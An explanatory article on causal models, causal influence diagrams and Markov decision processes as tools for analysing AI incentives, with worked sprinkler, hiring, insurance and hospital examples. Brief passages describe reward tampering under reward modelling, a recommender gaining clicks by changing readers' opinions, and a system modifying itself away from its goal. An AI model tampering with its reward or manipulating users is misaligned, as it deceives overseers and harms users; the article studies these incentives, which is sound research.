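# Causal models as a framework for problems in AI safety and ethics

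## What are causal models and Markov decision processes?

A causal model is a mathematical description of what affects what. It consists of variables, such as the weather, a user's opinion or an applicant's grade, joined by arrows that run from causes to their effects. Probabilities or functions specify how each effect depends on its causes. Statisticians and epidemiologists use such models to work out what effect a treatment would have before anyone gives it. Since about 2019, a group of AI researchers has used them to work out, from a diagram of a machine-learning system and its surroundings, what kinds of behaviour would raise the system's score.

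Causal models are attractive because many questions about safe and fair AI are already questions about cause and effect. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research collaboration that uses causal models to study AI systems, list influence, intention, harm, manipulation and fairness among the concepts that depend on causation. Whether a human overseer controls a system depends at least in part on whether the overseer's instructions affect what the system does. Similarly, whether a hiring program discriminates depends on whether an applicant's gender affects the result. Statistical association does not settle either question, as the example of a lawn with a sprinkler shows.

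### Seeing and doing

The example comes from Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis. Let S be 1 when the sprinkler is on and 0 when it is off, and let H be 1 when the grass is healthy and 0 when it is not. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. Multiplying these out gives the probability of each combination:

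| | Grass unhealthy (H=0) | Grass healthy (H=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler off (S=0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sprinkler on (S=1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose a passer-by sees healthy grass. The total probability of healthy grass is 0.5, and the row where the sprinkler is on contributes 0.45 to that total. So the probability that the sprinkler is on is P(S=1 | H=1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, where the upright bar means "given that".

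Suppose instead that a gardener tears up whatever is growing and lays healthy turf. The probability that the sprinkler is on is still 0.5, because new turf does nothing to the sprinkler. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory, writes do(H=1) for what the gardener did. This is an intervention, which means that someone sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. So P(S=1 | do(H=1)) = 0.5, although P(S=1 | H=1) = 0.9. In the other direction, intervening and observing give the same probability, since the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 whether someone switches the sprinkler on or it just happens to be on.

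The 0.5 can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table doesn't show the direction of the arrow between the sprinkler and the grass. The same four numbers would fit a garden in which a sensor runs the sprinkler whenever the grass looks healthy, and in that garden laying fresh turf would turn the sprinkler on nine times in ten.

This is the difference between a Bayesian network and a causal one. A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability table given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables gives the joint probability of everything:

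P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the lawn with the arrow S → H, this is P(s) × P(h | s), and the bottom right cell of the table is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The arrow H → S gives the same table, with P(H=1) = 0.5, P(S=1 | H=1) = 0.9 and P(S=1 | H=0) = 0.1, so both graphs are correct Bayesian networks for this lawn.

A causal Bayesian network has the same graph and tables as an ordinary Bayesian network, with the added assumption that each variable's table still holds when someone intervenes on the other variables. Under this assumption, we can compute the effect of do(X=x) by deleting the factor for X from the product and substituting x for X in the remaining factors. For do(H=1), deleting P(h | s) leaves P(s), so the sprinkler is on with probability 0.5. For do(S=1), deleting P(s) leaves P(h | S=1), so the grass is healthy with probability 0.9. If the arrow were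 drawn the wrong way, the same rule would give 0.9 for the first probability and 0.5 for the second, both of which are wrong for this lawn.

Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, argues that the arrows of an ordinary Bayesian network have no meaning of their own, just as an architect's construction lines correspond to nothing in the finished house. He worries that people draw a graph to summarise data and then, without noticing, start reading the arrows as causes. He proposes adding a node for each variable someone might intervene on, with the settings "idle" and "set to this value". This makes the assumption about interventions explicit in the graph, so that people who rely on it have to defend it.

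In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter discuss smoking and lung cancer. The two are correlated if smoking causes cancer, but also if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the second case, taking up smoking doesn't increase the risk of cancer. A graph containing only smoking and cancer fits the data in both cases, but in the second it gives the wrong answer about what happens to someone who starts smoking.

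### What would have happened

A third kind of question, called a counterfactual, is about what would have happened under an intervention, given what did happen. For example, if the grass is healthy, would it also have been healthy with the sprinkler off? The answer is the probability P(H(off)=1 | H=1), where H(off) is the health the grass would have with the sprinkler off.

A causal Bayesian network does not determine whether a particular healthy lawn would still have been healthy had the sprinkler been set differently. It can specify that 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off, but not whether the lawns that are healthy with it off would also be healthy with it on.

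A structural causal model makes it possible to compute counterfactuals. Each variable in the model is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own random input, so the random inputs together determine the value of every variable. The computation takes three steps. The first updates the probabilities of the random inputs based on what happened. The second replaces the function for the variable under intervention with a constant. The third computes the outcome from the updated probabilities and the modified set of functions.

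Two structural causal models could describe the lawn. In model A, 90% of lawns are healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off, and the other 10% are the opposite, perhaps because their soil drains badly and watering drowns them. In model B, 80% of lawns are healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off, 10% are healthy either way and 10% are unhealthy either way. In both models, how a lawn responds to the sprinkler is independent of whether the sprinkler is on.

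With the sprinkler on, 90% of lawns are healthy in model A, and 80% + 10% = 90% are healthy in model B. With it off, 10% are healthy in both. The two models therefore give the same table and the same result for every possible experiment on the sprinkler or the grass, however many lawns are included.

They disagree about the counterfactual. In model A, healthy grass has two possible histories: a lawn that follows the sprinkler with the sprinkler on (probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), or a contrary lawn with it off (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). Only the contrary lawn would be healthy with the sprinkler off, so the answer is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. In model B, healthy grass means either a lawn that follows the sprinkler with the sprinkler on (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) or a lawn that thrives anyway (0.1). Only the second would survive without the sprinkler, and the answer is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. (Carey makes the same point with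 a pair of models like these, but prints shares of 90%, 5% and 5% for the second, which would make 95% of sprinkled lawns healthy.)

The choice of model can change a counterfactual probability only within limits. A lawn can respond to a sprinkler in four ways: it thrives only with the sprinkler on, thrives only with it off, thrives regardless or dies regardless. Heckerman and Shachter, using a construction by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, treat these four responses as the values of a variable, which they call a mechanism. The shares of lawns that respond in each way must add up to one, and experiments fix two more facts about them, which leaves one share free. If a share t of lawns thrives regardless, the counterfactual probability is 0.1 + t, where t can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Models A and B are the two ends of that range. Dawid shows that this is the general situation when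 the question is whether one event caused another in a particular case. Data put bounds on the probability and fix it at one value only in very special cases.

The bounds in the lawn example are narrow because the sprinkler has such a large effect on the grass. If the grass had a 50% chance of being healthy whether the sprinkler was on or off, the same reasoning would give bounds of 0.5 and 1. No experiment can determine where the true value lies within the bounds, so some statisticians object to relying on such quantities at all. Specifying a full structural causal model is also difficult in practice, because it needs a probability for each way a variable could respond to its causes. A variable with two values and three yes-or-no causes has 2⁸ = 256 possible ways of responding.

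Pearl arranges the three kinds of question as a ladder, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. A Bayesian network is enough for questions about association, and a causal Bayesian network is enough for questions about intervention as well. Counterfactual questions need a structural causal model.

### Reading independence off the graph

Many of the results about AI systems follow from the shape of the graph alone, without these numbers. They rely on a test called d-separation, which determines whether one variable can carry information about another, given the variables already observed.

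The lawn needs a few more variables to show how the test works. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the soil, wet soil keeps the grass healthy, and the sprinkler also raises the water bill. Say that it rains one day in nine, independently of the sprinkler, that the soil is wet if there is rain or sprinkling or both, and that grass on wet soil is healthy nine times in ten while grass on dry soil never is. (These figures give back the original 0.9 and 0.1.)

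The path sprinkler → soil → grass is a chain. The state of the sprinkler gives information about the grass only through the soil. Once someone observes that the soil is wet, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 whether or not the sprinkler was on, so observing the middle of the chain blocks the flow of information.

The path bill ← sprinkler → soil is a fork. A high water bill is evidence of wet soil because the sprinkler causes both, though neither causes the other. If one already knows that the sprinkler was on, the bill gives no further information about the soil. Here too, observing the middle variable blocks the path.

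The path sprinkler → soil ← rain is a collider, which behaves the opposite way. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so the path is blocked when the soil is unobserved. Observing the soil opens the path. Given wet soil, the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9, since there is usually no other explanation. Given wet soil and rain, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the rain alone explains the wetness. Observing an effect of the soil, such as healthy grass, also opens the path.

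In general, a set of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. If it does, the two variables are independent given the set in every model with that graph. Otherwise, they are dependent given the set in at least one such model and, according to a result Carey cites, in almost all of them.

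The test also explains why data alone rarely reveal the direction of the arrows. With three variables in a row, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and observational data cannot distinguish them. Only the collider A → B ← C implies different independencies. Dawid is therefore sceptical of much work on causal discovery, which infers a graph from observed independencies and then treats its arrows as causes.

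### Adding a decision

The models described so far don't include choices. An influence diagram is a graph in which some variables are decisions and others are utilities. The system chooses the value of a decision variable, which researchers draw as a rectangle. A utility variable, usually drawn as a diamond, is a number that designers built or trained the system to make large.

The lawn example becomes an influence diagram if an automatic controller chooses S and we add a utility U, which is 1 for healthy grass and 0 for unhealthy grass, minus 0.2 for water whenever the sprinkler runs. The diagram has the paths sprinkler → soil → grass → utility and sprinkler → utility. Every variable except S already has a probability table. The table for S is the policy, the rule by which the system picks a decision from what it observes, and the system or the process that trains it fills it in. The diagram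 is then an ordinary causal Bayesian network, and we can compute the expected utility, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for "always on" and 0.1 for "always off".

Arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the system observes when it decides. Adding a link from rain to the sprinkler allows new policies, such as "on unless it rains". Under this policy, the controller saves water in the one case in nine when it rains, and the expected utility is 0.9. In the other eight cases it is 0.7. The average is about 0.72, compared with 0.7 without the link.

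A causal influence diagram is an influence diagram in which every arrow stands for cause and effect. An ordinary influence diagram has to get only the probabilities right, and Heckerman and Shachter give an example in which such a diagram misses a causal effect. Someone bets heads or tails on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whatever the bet, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though changing the bet on any particular toss changes whether the person wins. Their own "causal influence diagram", the first use of the name among the works discussed here, guards against such omissions, but it requires causal arrows only where the decisions have effects, while the safety literature requires them throughout the graph.

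Decision analysts originally drew these diagrams to help a person choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of a system trained to maximise an objective, including which variables the system would benefit from observing, reacting to or controlling. For counterfactual questions, the paper uses the structural causal influence model, a version with fixed functions and a separate source of randomness for each variable. It becomes a structural causal model once a policy is specified.

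Some of their definitions need a nested counterfactual, in which one hypothetical supplies the input to another. In the lawn example, if the controller's policy is "always off", we can ask what the utility would be if the sprinkler stayed off but the grass were as healthy as it would have been with the sprinkler on. To compute this, we run the model once with the sprinkler on and record the state of the grass. We then run it again with the same values for all the chance sources, the sprinkler off, and the grass set to the recorded state. The expected utility is 0.9, since the grass does well and nobody pays for water. The policy's actual expected utility is 0.1, and the difference of 0.8 is the part of the sprinkler's effect that passes through the grass. The water bill contributes −0.2, which brings the total effect to 0.6. An effect that passes only along chosen arrows is called a path-specific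 effect.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a website that decides which posts to show someone. The posts influence the person's opinions, and the utility is the number of clicks, which depends on both the posts and the opinions. The nested counterfactual is the number of clicks the posts would get if the person held the opinions that a different set of posts would have produced. It isolates the clicks the website gains by changing the person's opinions.

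### Where the diagrams came from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), they recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their original article did not appear in a journal until *Decision Analysis* reprinted it in 2005, according to Horvitz's *From the Guest Editor* (2005). Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s and later gave them a causal interpretation. In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), he attributes the original diagrams' modest effect on automated reasoning to their lack of formal underpinnings, which Bayesian networks had from the start. Heckerman and Shachter tried to join the two traditions in 1994, and in 2002 Dawid combined influence diagrams with interventions and described the version with fixed functions that safety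 researchers later adopted. Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents with separate utilities, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats as the first work to combine Pearl's ideas with game theory. Researchers began applying this work to AI safety in 2019. Carey remembers conversations that year with Tom Everitt, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, about whether Pearl's models might be relevant to AI safety. That September, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues published *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which set out graphical tests for what a system has an incentive to observe or change. The test for observations extended results that Fagiuoli and Zaffalon had published in 1998 and Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001.

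Researchers still use these diagrams. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) presents a method in which language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their task before they act and revise it as they go. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same formalism to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Markov decision processes

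Howard also wrote an early book on Markov decision processes, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). A Markov decision process (MDP) is a step-by-step task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. An MDP consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action, and the reward for each pair. The goal is to choose actions that make the sum of rewards large, often with later rewards discounted.

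The lawn example becomes an MDP when the decision repeats every day. The state is the condition of the soil and grass each morning, the action is to run the sprinkler or not, and the reward is the day's utility. In the causal influence diagram, each state has an information link to that day's action and arrows to that day's reward and the next day's state. Each action also has arrows to that day's reward and the next day's state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the MDP a template model, meaning that the arrows come with the model and need not be discovered from data.

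The most useful property of an MDP is that the future is independent of the past given the present state and action. This follows from d-separation, because every path from the past to the future runs through the present state or action in a chain or a fork, so observing both blocks every path. A policy based only on today's lawn can therefore do as well as one based on the entire summer. This holds only if the state includes everything about the past that helps to predict the future. If grass dies after three dry days in a row, for example, the state must include the number of consecutive dry days so far, as well as whether the grass is healthy this morning.

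In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from its rewards, usually without knowing the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The diagram represents those unknown probabilities as one more variable, with an arrow into every state after the first. This variable forms a fork that the present state does not block, so past outcomes are informative again, including past rewards if the system does not know in advance how rewards depend on states and actions. In that case, the diagram needs an arrow from each reward to later decisions. Many treatments of influence diagrams forbid arrows out of a utility variable, but Everitt and colleagues dropped that rule in 2019, saying that it made MDPs awkward to model.

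## Why can one kind of diagram represent most machine-learning tasks?

The same kind of diagram can represent a sprinkler, a website and a Markov decision process (MDP) because a graph with enough arrows can fit any probability distribution over its variables, and any finite interaction can be written as an MDP if its state includes enough of the past. But a diagram that can fit any distribution doesn't rule any out, so neither fact shows that a particular diagram is useful.

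### Graphs with every arrow

Put any finite set of variables in any order. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A Bayesian network in which each variable has an arrow from every earlier one can represent any joint distribution, because the chain rule holds for any distribution. The graph therefore implies no independencies.

The assumptions in a graph therefore lie in the arrows that its author leaves out. Take rain, the sprinkler, the soil and the grass, each with two values. The full graph needs 15 probabilities, because there are 16 combinations of values and the last probability follows from the others. The graph in the previous section needs only eight: one for rain, one for the sprinkler, four for the soil and two for the grass. It needs fewer because it includes assumptions that could be false, such as that the sprinkler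 runs independently of the rain. That assumption would be wrong if a gardener switched the sprinkler off on wet days.

If the arrows stand for causes, even a graph with every possible arrow implies something about the effects of interventions. The graph sprinkler → grass has every arrow that two variables allow, so it fits any table of their four joint probabilities. But it also implies that laying new turf will not start the sprinkler, and that nothing else affects both. The graph smoking → cancer also has every possible arrow, and it is wrong if a gene causes both. The chain rule guarantees that some graph fits the data, but not that its arrows are causal.

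### The whole history as the state

If a lawn dies after three dry days, its state must include a count of dry days. If nobody knows which parts of the past matter, the state can include the entire past.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a very general description of how a system interacts with its environment. The probability of each observation may depend on everything that has happened so far, and so may the rule by which the system picks actions. This interaction is an MDP if the state is defined as the complete record of observations and actions. Each step adds an action and the observation that follows it to the record, so the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

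The same method works for rewards. Suppose a designer can assign a utility u to every history. Let the reward at each step be the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one.

This MDP is close to useless for learning because the system never returns to a state within a run. It can't learn from repetition unless someone adds an assumption about which histories are alike. With two possible observations and two actions a day, the number of possible histories grows to 4³⁰, more than a billion billion, after thirty days. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites this growth as one reason to study rewards that depend only on the present step.

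### The standard tasks

Most machine-learning tasks need far fewer arrows than these arguments allow. The tasks differ in what the system observes and what its decision can affect.

| Task | Information links into the decision | What the decision affects |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The input | The score for this answer |
| Contextual bandit | The context | This round's reward |
| Known MDP | The present state | The next state, and so later rewards |
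| Unknown MDP | The present state and all earlier states, actions and rewards | The next state, and so later rewards |
| Partly observed MDP | Present and earlier observations, with earlier actions and rewards | The next state, and so later rewards |

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labeled with correct answers. It receives an input, such as a photograph, and gives an answer. The score depends on that answer and on the label, which is the target variable. The label and the input are also connected, often by an arrow from label to input because, for example, the animal in front of the camera causes the picture. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, leave out any arrow from the answer to the label, because the labels in training don't depend on the system's answers. A published forecast of a share price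 can break this assumption, since traders may react to it, and the diagram then needs an arrow from the answer to the label.

In a contextual bandit, a system observes a context, picks an action and receives a reward for that action alone. For example, a news site might choose a headline for each visitor. The diagram has arrows from context to action, from context to reward and from action to reward. If we average over the label in the supervised-learning diagram and remove it, the result is almost the same, though the connection between input and reward may then come from a common cause.

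In practice, the two tasks differ in their feedback. The label of a photograph is enough to score every possible answer, but a click gives no information about the headlines that the site didn't show. A diagram can represent this difference only if it covers several rounds, with information links from past labels in one task and from past rewards in the other.

An MDP adds an arrow to the bandit diagram, from the action to the next state. If today's headline changes what the visitor wants to read tomorrow, the news site's problem is an MDP, and a bandit diagram of it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues make the reward depend on the state alone, which removes the arrow from action to reward that represented the water bill in the lawn controller example. This makes little difference, because the next state can include a record of the action.

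In a known MDP, adding links from past outcomes to the agent's decisions would do no harm, but it wouldn't help the agent choose. In an unknown MDP, the agent needs these links because past outcomes are evidence about how the environment works. Everitt and colleagues represent the unknown facts about rewards as a separate variable, with an arrow into every reward.

A lawn controller that can observe the soil only through a moisture sensor has a partly observed MDP. In the diagram, each state has an arrow to an observation, and the observation, instead of the state, is linked to the action. Suppose the soil is dry half the time and doesn't change overnight, and the sensor is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One "dry" reading raises the probability of dry soil to 0.8. A second the next day raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so it helps to remember yesterday's reading.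 The unknown MDP is a special case in which the unknown facts are a part of the state that never changes and that the system can't see.

### Many decisions as one

All the sequential diagrams above have a decision at every step, but a modeller can replace these with a single decision whose values are complete policies. This decision has an arrow to every action, and each action becomes an ordinary variable that follows the chosen policy. A lawn controller that sees each morning whether it is raining has four fixed rules for the day: always on, always off, on only in the rain, and on unless it rains. Over a week, that makes 4⁷ = 16,384 policies, counting only those that ignore earlier days. Choosing the best of these policies gives the same expected utility as choosing the seven daily rules together.

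This version is closer to how engineers build many systems. Training selects a policy, which the system then runs, often without receiving any reward. Everitt and colleagues call the utility at that stage "a kind of fiction", but it still helps predict what the system does because the system acts as if the training reward were still there.

The single decision has no information links, because what the system observes is part of the definition of each policy. We need the longer diagram to work out how much an observation helps the system. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows both policies and information links in one diagram, by giving each decision an extra parent that represents the rule used to make it.

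### Three safety proposals as diagrams

Everitt and colleagues drew these diagrams to compare proposals for training advanced AI systems safely. Two of the proposals, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), are meant to make a system learn what a person wants, and they sound alike when described in words.

In reward modelling, people give feedback on what the system has done, for example by choosing the better of two attempts, and a learned model turns the feedback into rewards. The person's preferences are a variable that the system never observes. They affect the reward only through the feedback:

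preferences → feedback → reward

In CIRL, a person and a system act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In the diagram, an arrow runs directly from the person's preferences to the reward. The preferences also affect the person's actions, which the system observes and can learn from. Those actions change the environment too. For example, a person who makes coffee shows that they want coffee and also produces some. In reward modelling, the person's feedback does not change the state.

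The difference between the diagrams for reward modelling and CIRL matters most when people make mistakes. If someone gives bad feedback in reward modelling, the reward itself changes, and a system that maximises it will do what the bad feedback favours. The feedback also depends on the system's own past actions, which makes reward tampering possible. In CIRL, a person's mistaken action can mislead the system about the reward but can't change it.

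The arrow from preferences to reward in CIRL is much easier to draw than to implement, so it is a weaker advantage than it looks. No engineer can measure a person's preferences and compute a reward from them, and a CIRL system may remain unsure how much reward it has earned even after the task is over. The system has to rely on an assumption about how people's actions reflect what they want. It will aim at the wrong thing if that assumption is wrong, and the graph does not show whether the assumption is right.

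In debate, two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a person decides which was more convincing. The diagram has a set of decisions and a utility for each system, and both utilities depend on the person's judgement. The person can therefore reward an answer about climate policy without waiting a century for the result. But the diagram has no variable for whether the answer is correct, so correctness affects the reward only to the extent that good arguments persuade people better than bad ones.

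### Can a reward express every goal?

All of these diagrams require that a designer can express the goal as a sum of numbers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed this way, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

A small example shows where it can fail. A robot goes left or right twice, and its owner wants it to go the same way both times. LL and RR are both good, and LR and RL are both bad. Suppose that the reward at each step depends only on the step and the direction. Let the first step pay a for left and b for right, and let the second pay c for left and d for right. Then

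LL + RR = (a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c) = LR + RL

If both good histories had a higher total reward than both bad ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, so no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting the second step doesn't help, even if the discount depends on the first action. LL beats LR only if the second step gives more reward for left than for right, but RR beats RL only if it gives more for right than for left.

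Including the first action in the state fixes this, because the reward at the second step can then be 1 for repeating the first direction and 0 for changing it.

Abel and colleagues give essentially this example, with the labels of the second step swapped. They also give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid. They prove that such failures occur whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases. If the designer knows the environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but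 no single reward that works in both.

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from four classic conditions on preferences between gambles over histories:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The comparisons never go in circles.
- Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. This is called independence.
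- For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences that meet these conditions correspond to a utility for each history, and the subtraction described earlier turns that utility into a reward. That reward may depend on the entire past, but it can be made to depend only on the present step if and only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition. Under this condition, putting the same step in front of two continuations may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. The robot owner's preferences violate this condition because left is the better continuation after a first step to the left but the worse one after a first step to the right.

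A reward machine is one compromise between basing rewards on a single step and basing them on the whole history. It has a few internal states that track selected facts about the past, so it can give different rewards for the same step after different histories. For the robot, it only has to remember the first direction. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that these machines have the same limits as regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express every ranking of policies that ordinary rewards can. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that they can't express requirements on an endless sequence, whereas temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can.

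Causal influence diagrams are less restricted than MDPs here. A diagram of the robot can avoid the problem by using one utility variable with arrows from both actions. The example is therefore an objection to leaving the first action out of the state, not to diagrams in general.

Some goals can't be expressed as a reward even with a larger state. Suppose a gardener wants the healthiest grass but may use no more than 10 litres of water a day on average. Plan A scores 3 for grass and uses 10 litres, and plan B scores 5 and uses 12. The gardener must prefer A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the plan and doing nothing, which scores 0 and uses no water. The mixture with A scores 1.5 and uses 5 litres on average, and the mixture with B scores 2.5 and uses 6. Both are within the limit, so the gardener should now prefer the one with B, and this reversal violates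 independence. A larger state can't help, because the limit applies to an average over possible histories and not to anything that happens within one of them. Bowling and colleagues give a similar case.

A larger state partly solves the problem of representing aversion to risk. Imagine a system that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts three times the variance from the average, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the better policy has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state solves this, and rewards can then favor the right choice. But the penalty also violates independence when used as a general way to rank gambles. A certain 1 is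 better than a certain 0, so independence requires an even gamble between them to be better than a certain 0 too. With the penalty, that gamble scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse.

One response is to use several reward numbers without adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some reward of this kind. An influence diagram lacks this advantage because it adds a system's utilities into one total.

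### Several agents

In a diagram with several agents, each decision and each utility belongs to one of them. Hammond and colleagues call such a diagram a causal game if fixing every agent's policy always produces a causal Bayesian network. A common way to predict the agents' behavior is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone.

Games break the usual assumption in causal models that intervening on one variable leaves the probability tables of the others unchanged. People and trained systems may change their policies when they learn of an intervention. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a variable for each probability table and each policy, with arrows into a policy from whatever the agent considers when choosing it.

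They illustrate this with a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and a firm's automated hiring system, whose only input is whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker. A degree costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium of this game, nobody gets a degree and the system hires only people without one.

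Suppose the government now sends everyone to university. If the hiring system's policy is already fixed, the system rejects them all, and the worker's expected utility is −1.5, the average cost of the degree. If the firm hears of the plan first and retrains the system, the firm can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree. Hiring then gives the firm an average of 0.5, compared with −0.5 for rejecting, so the system hires everyone and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The two cases differ only in whether the intervention comes before or after the choice of policy.

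The game also has equilibria in which people get degrees. Depending on the equilibrium, the worker's expected utility without any intervention is 5, 4 or 3.5. A causal question about a game may therefore have more than one answer, and the model doesn't determine which is right.

Hammond and colleagues also apply the method to a British regulator's proposal to stop home insurers from charging new customers less than existing ones. The regulator expected customers to be better off on average. In a model with two firms and figures from the real market, new customers pay £206 before the ban and renewing customers pay £244. After the ban, one firm charges everyone £288 and the other charges £250. The average customer's gain from having insurance falls from £52 to about £23, because so many customers never switch that firms do better by keeping prices high. The model assumes perfectly rational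 firms and customers, which the researchers admit is unrealistic, so it is better evidence that the regulator's reasoning had a gap than that prices would have risen.

### What fits badly

Some situations fit a causal graph only after the modeller describes them differently. For example, price and demand affect each other, and a graph without cycles can't show this directly. The usual solution is to unroll the loop in time, so that today's price affects today's demand, which affects tomorrow's price. This needs data or assumptions about how fast price and demand respond, and a model of a market in balance has neither.

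A model that keeps the loop can have several solutions or none. If two switches each copy the other, both could be on or both could be off. If the first copies the second and the second does the opposite of the first, no setting is consistent. The policies in a causal game can also form loops. The worker's best policy depends on the hiring system's policy and vice versa, so the game can have several equilibria.

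Another difficulty is that some variables exist only if certain things happen. An applicant can appeal against a rejection, but an accepted applicant has nothing to appeal. A game tree, which has a separate branch for each course of events, leaves the appeal out of the acceptance branch. In a causal graph every variable always has a value, so the modeller must invent one such as "no appeal". The modeller can then use the graph to calculate what would happen if an accepted applicant won an appeal, even though the question makes no sense. Hammond and colleagues prove that any finite game tree can be converted into a diagram with the same equilibria, so the conversion loses nothing needed to predict rational play. Trees are more flexible but can be much larger, since ten yes-or-no variables can produce 1,024 branches.

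Causal relations may also change. If a sprinkler wets the soil in summer but freezes in winter, adding a variable for the season is enough to represent the change. A change in the direction of causation is harder to represent. If a timer runs the sprinkler on weekdays and a soil sensor runs it at weekends, a single graph of soil and sprinkler would need arrows both ways, and only unrolling the graph over time avoids a cycle. When people don't know which causal model is true, the game can include that uncertainty, as in the "causal Bayesian game" of *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), but this still requires a list of candidate models. Everitt and colleagues identify a case where such a list would be hard to write, in which a system starts out pursuing a goal and then modifies or damages itself until it no longer does.

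A correct diagram can also have too little detail to be useful. If we model the news site as an MDP with one state variable, that variable contains the reader's opinions, the stock of articles and everything else that matters. The site's choice today affects later clicks through the state, as in every MDP. The site might get those clicks by learning which articles to commission or by making the reader angrier, but both appear as the same arrow. Similarly, if one state variable contains both an applicant's gender and grades, the graph has no separate paths for their effects. Everitt and colleagues describe the choice between lumping and splitting variables as a trade-off between detail and the big picture. Ethical questions usually depend on the detail. Splitting the reader's opinions and the stock of articles into separate variables doesn't change the probabilities, but it lets us ask how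 many of the clicks come from changing the reader's mind.

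## How are the decision and target variables chosen?

A hospital wants to offer extra nursing care to the patients who need it most, and it uses a machine-learning system to rate every patient. To draw a causal influence diagram of this system, a modeller can work through five questions:

1. What does the system set? It sets the rating, so the rating is the decision variable.
2. What does it observe first? It sees the patient's insurance claims from last year, so the claims get an information link to the rating.
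3. What do its designers score it on? They compare the rating with the cost of the patient's care in the following year. Cost is the target variable, and the utility measures how close the rating comes to it.
4. What does the target stand in for? The hospital cares about how ill people are, and cost is a proxy for that. Need for care gets its own variable, with an arrow to cost.
5. What else do people care about? Some patients find it harder to see a doctor, which lowers their costs, and this may depend on their race. Race and access to doctors both belong in the diagram, as does whether the patient gets the extra care.

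The first three answers are enough to predict how the system will rate patients. The hospital needs the last two to find out whether the ratings serve its purpose. If the modeller left out cost, the utility would seem to depend directly on need and access, and the diagram would not show that the target is a proxy.

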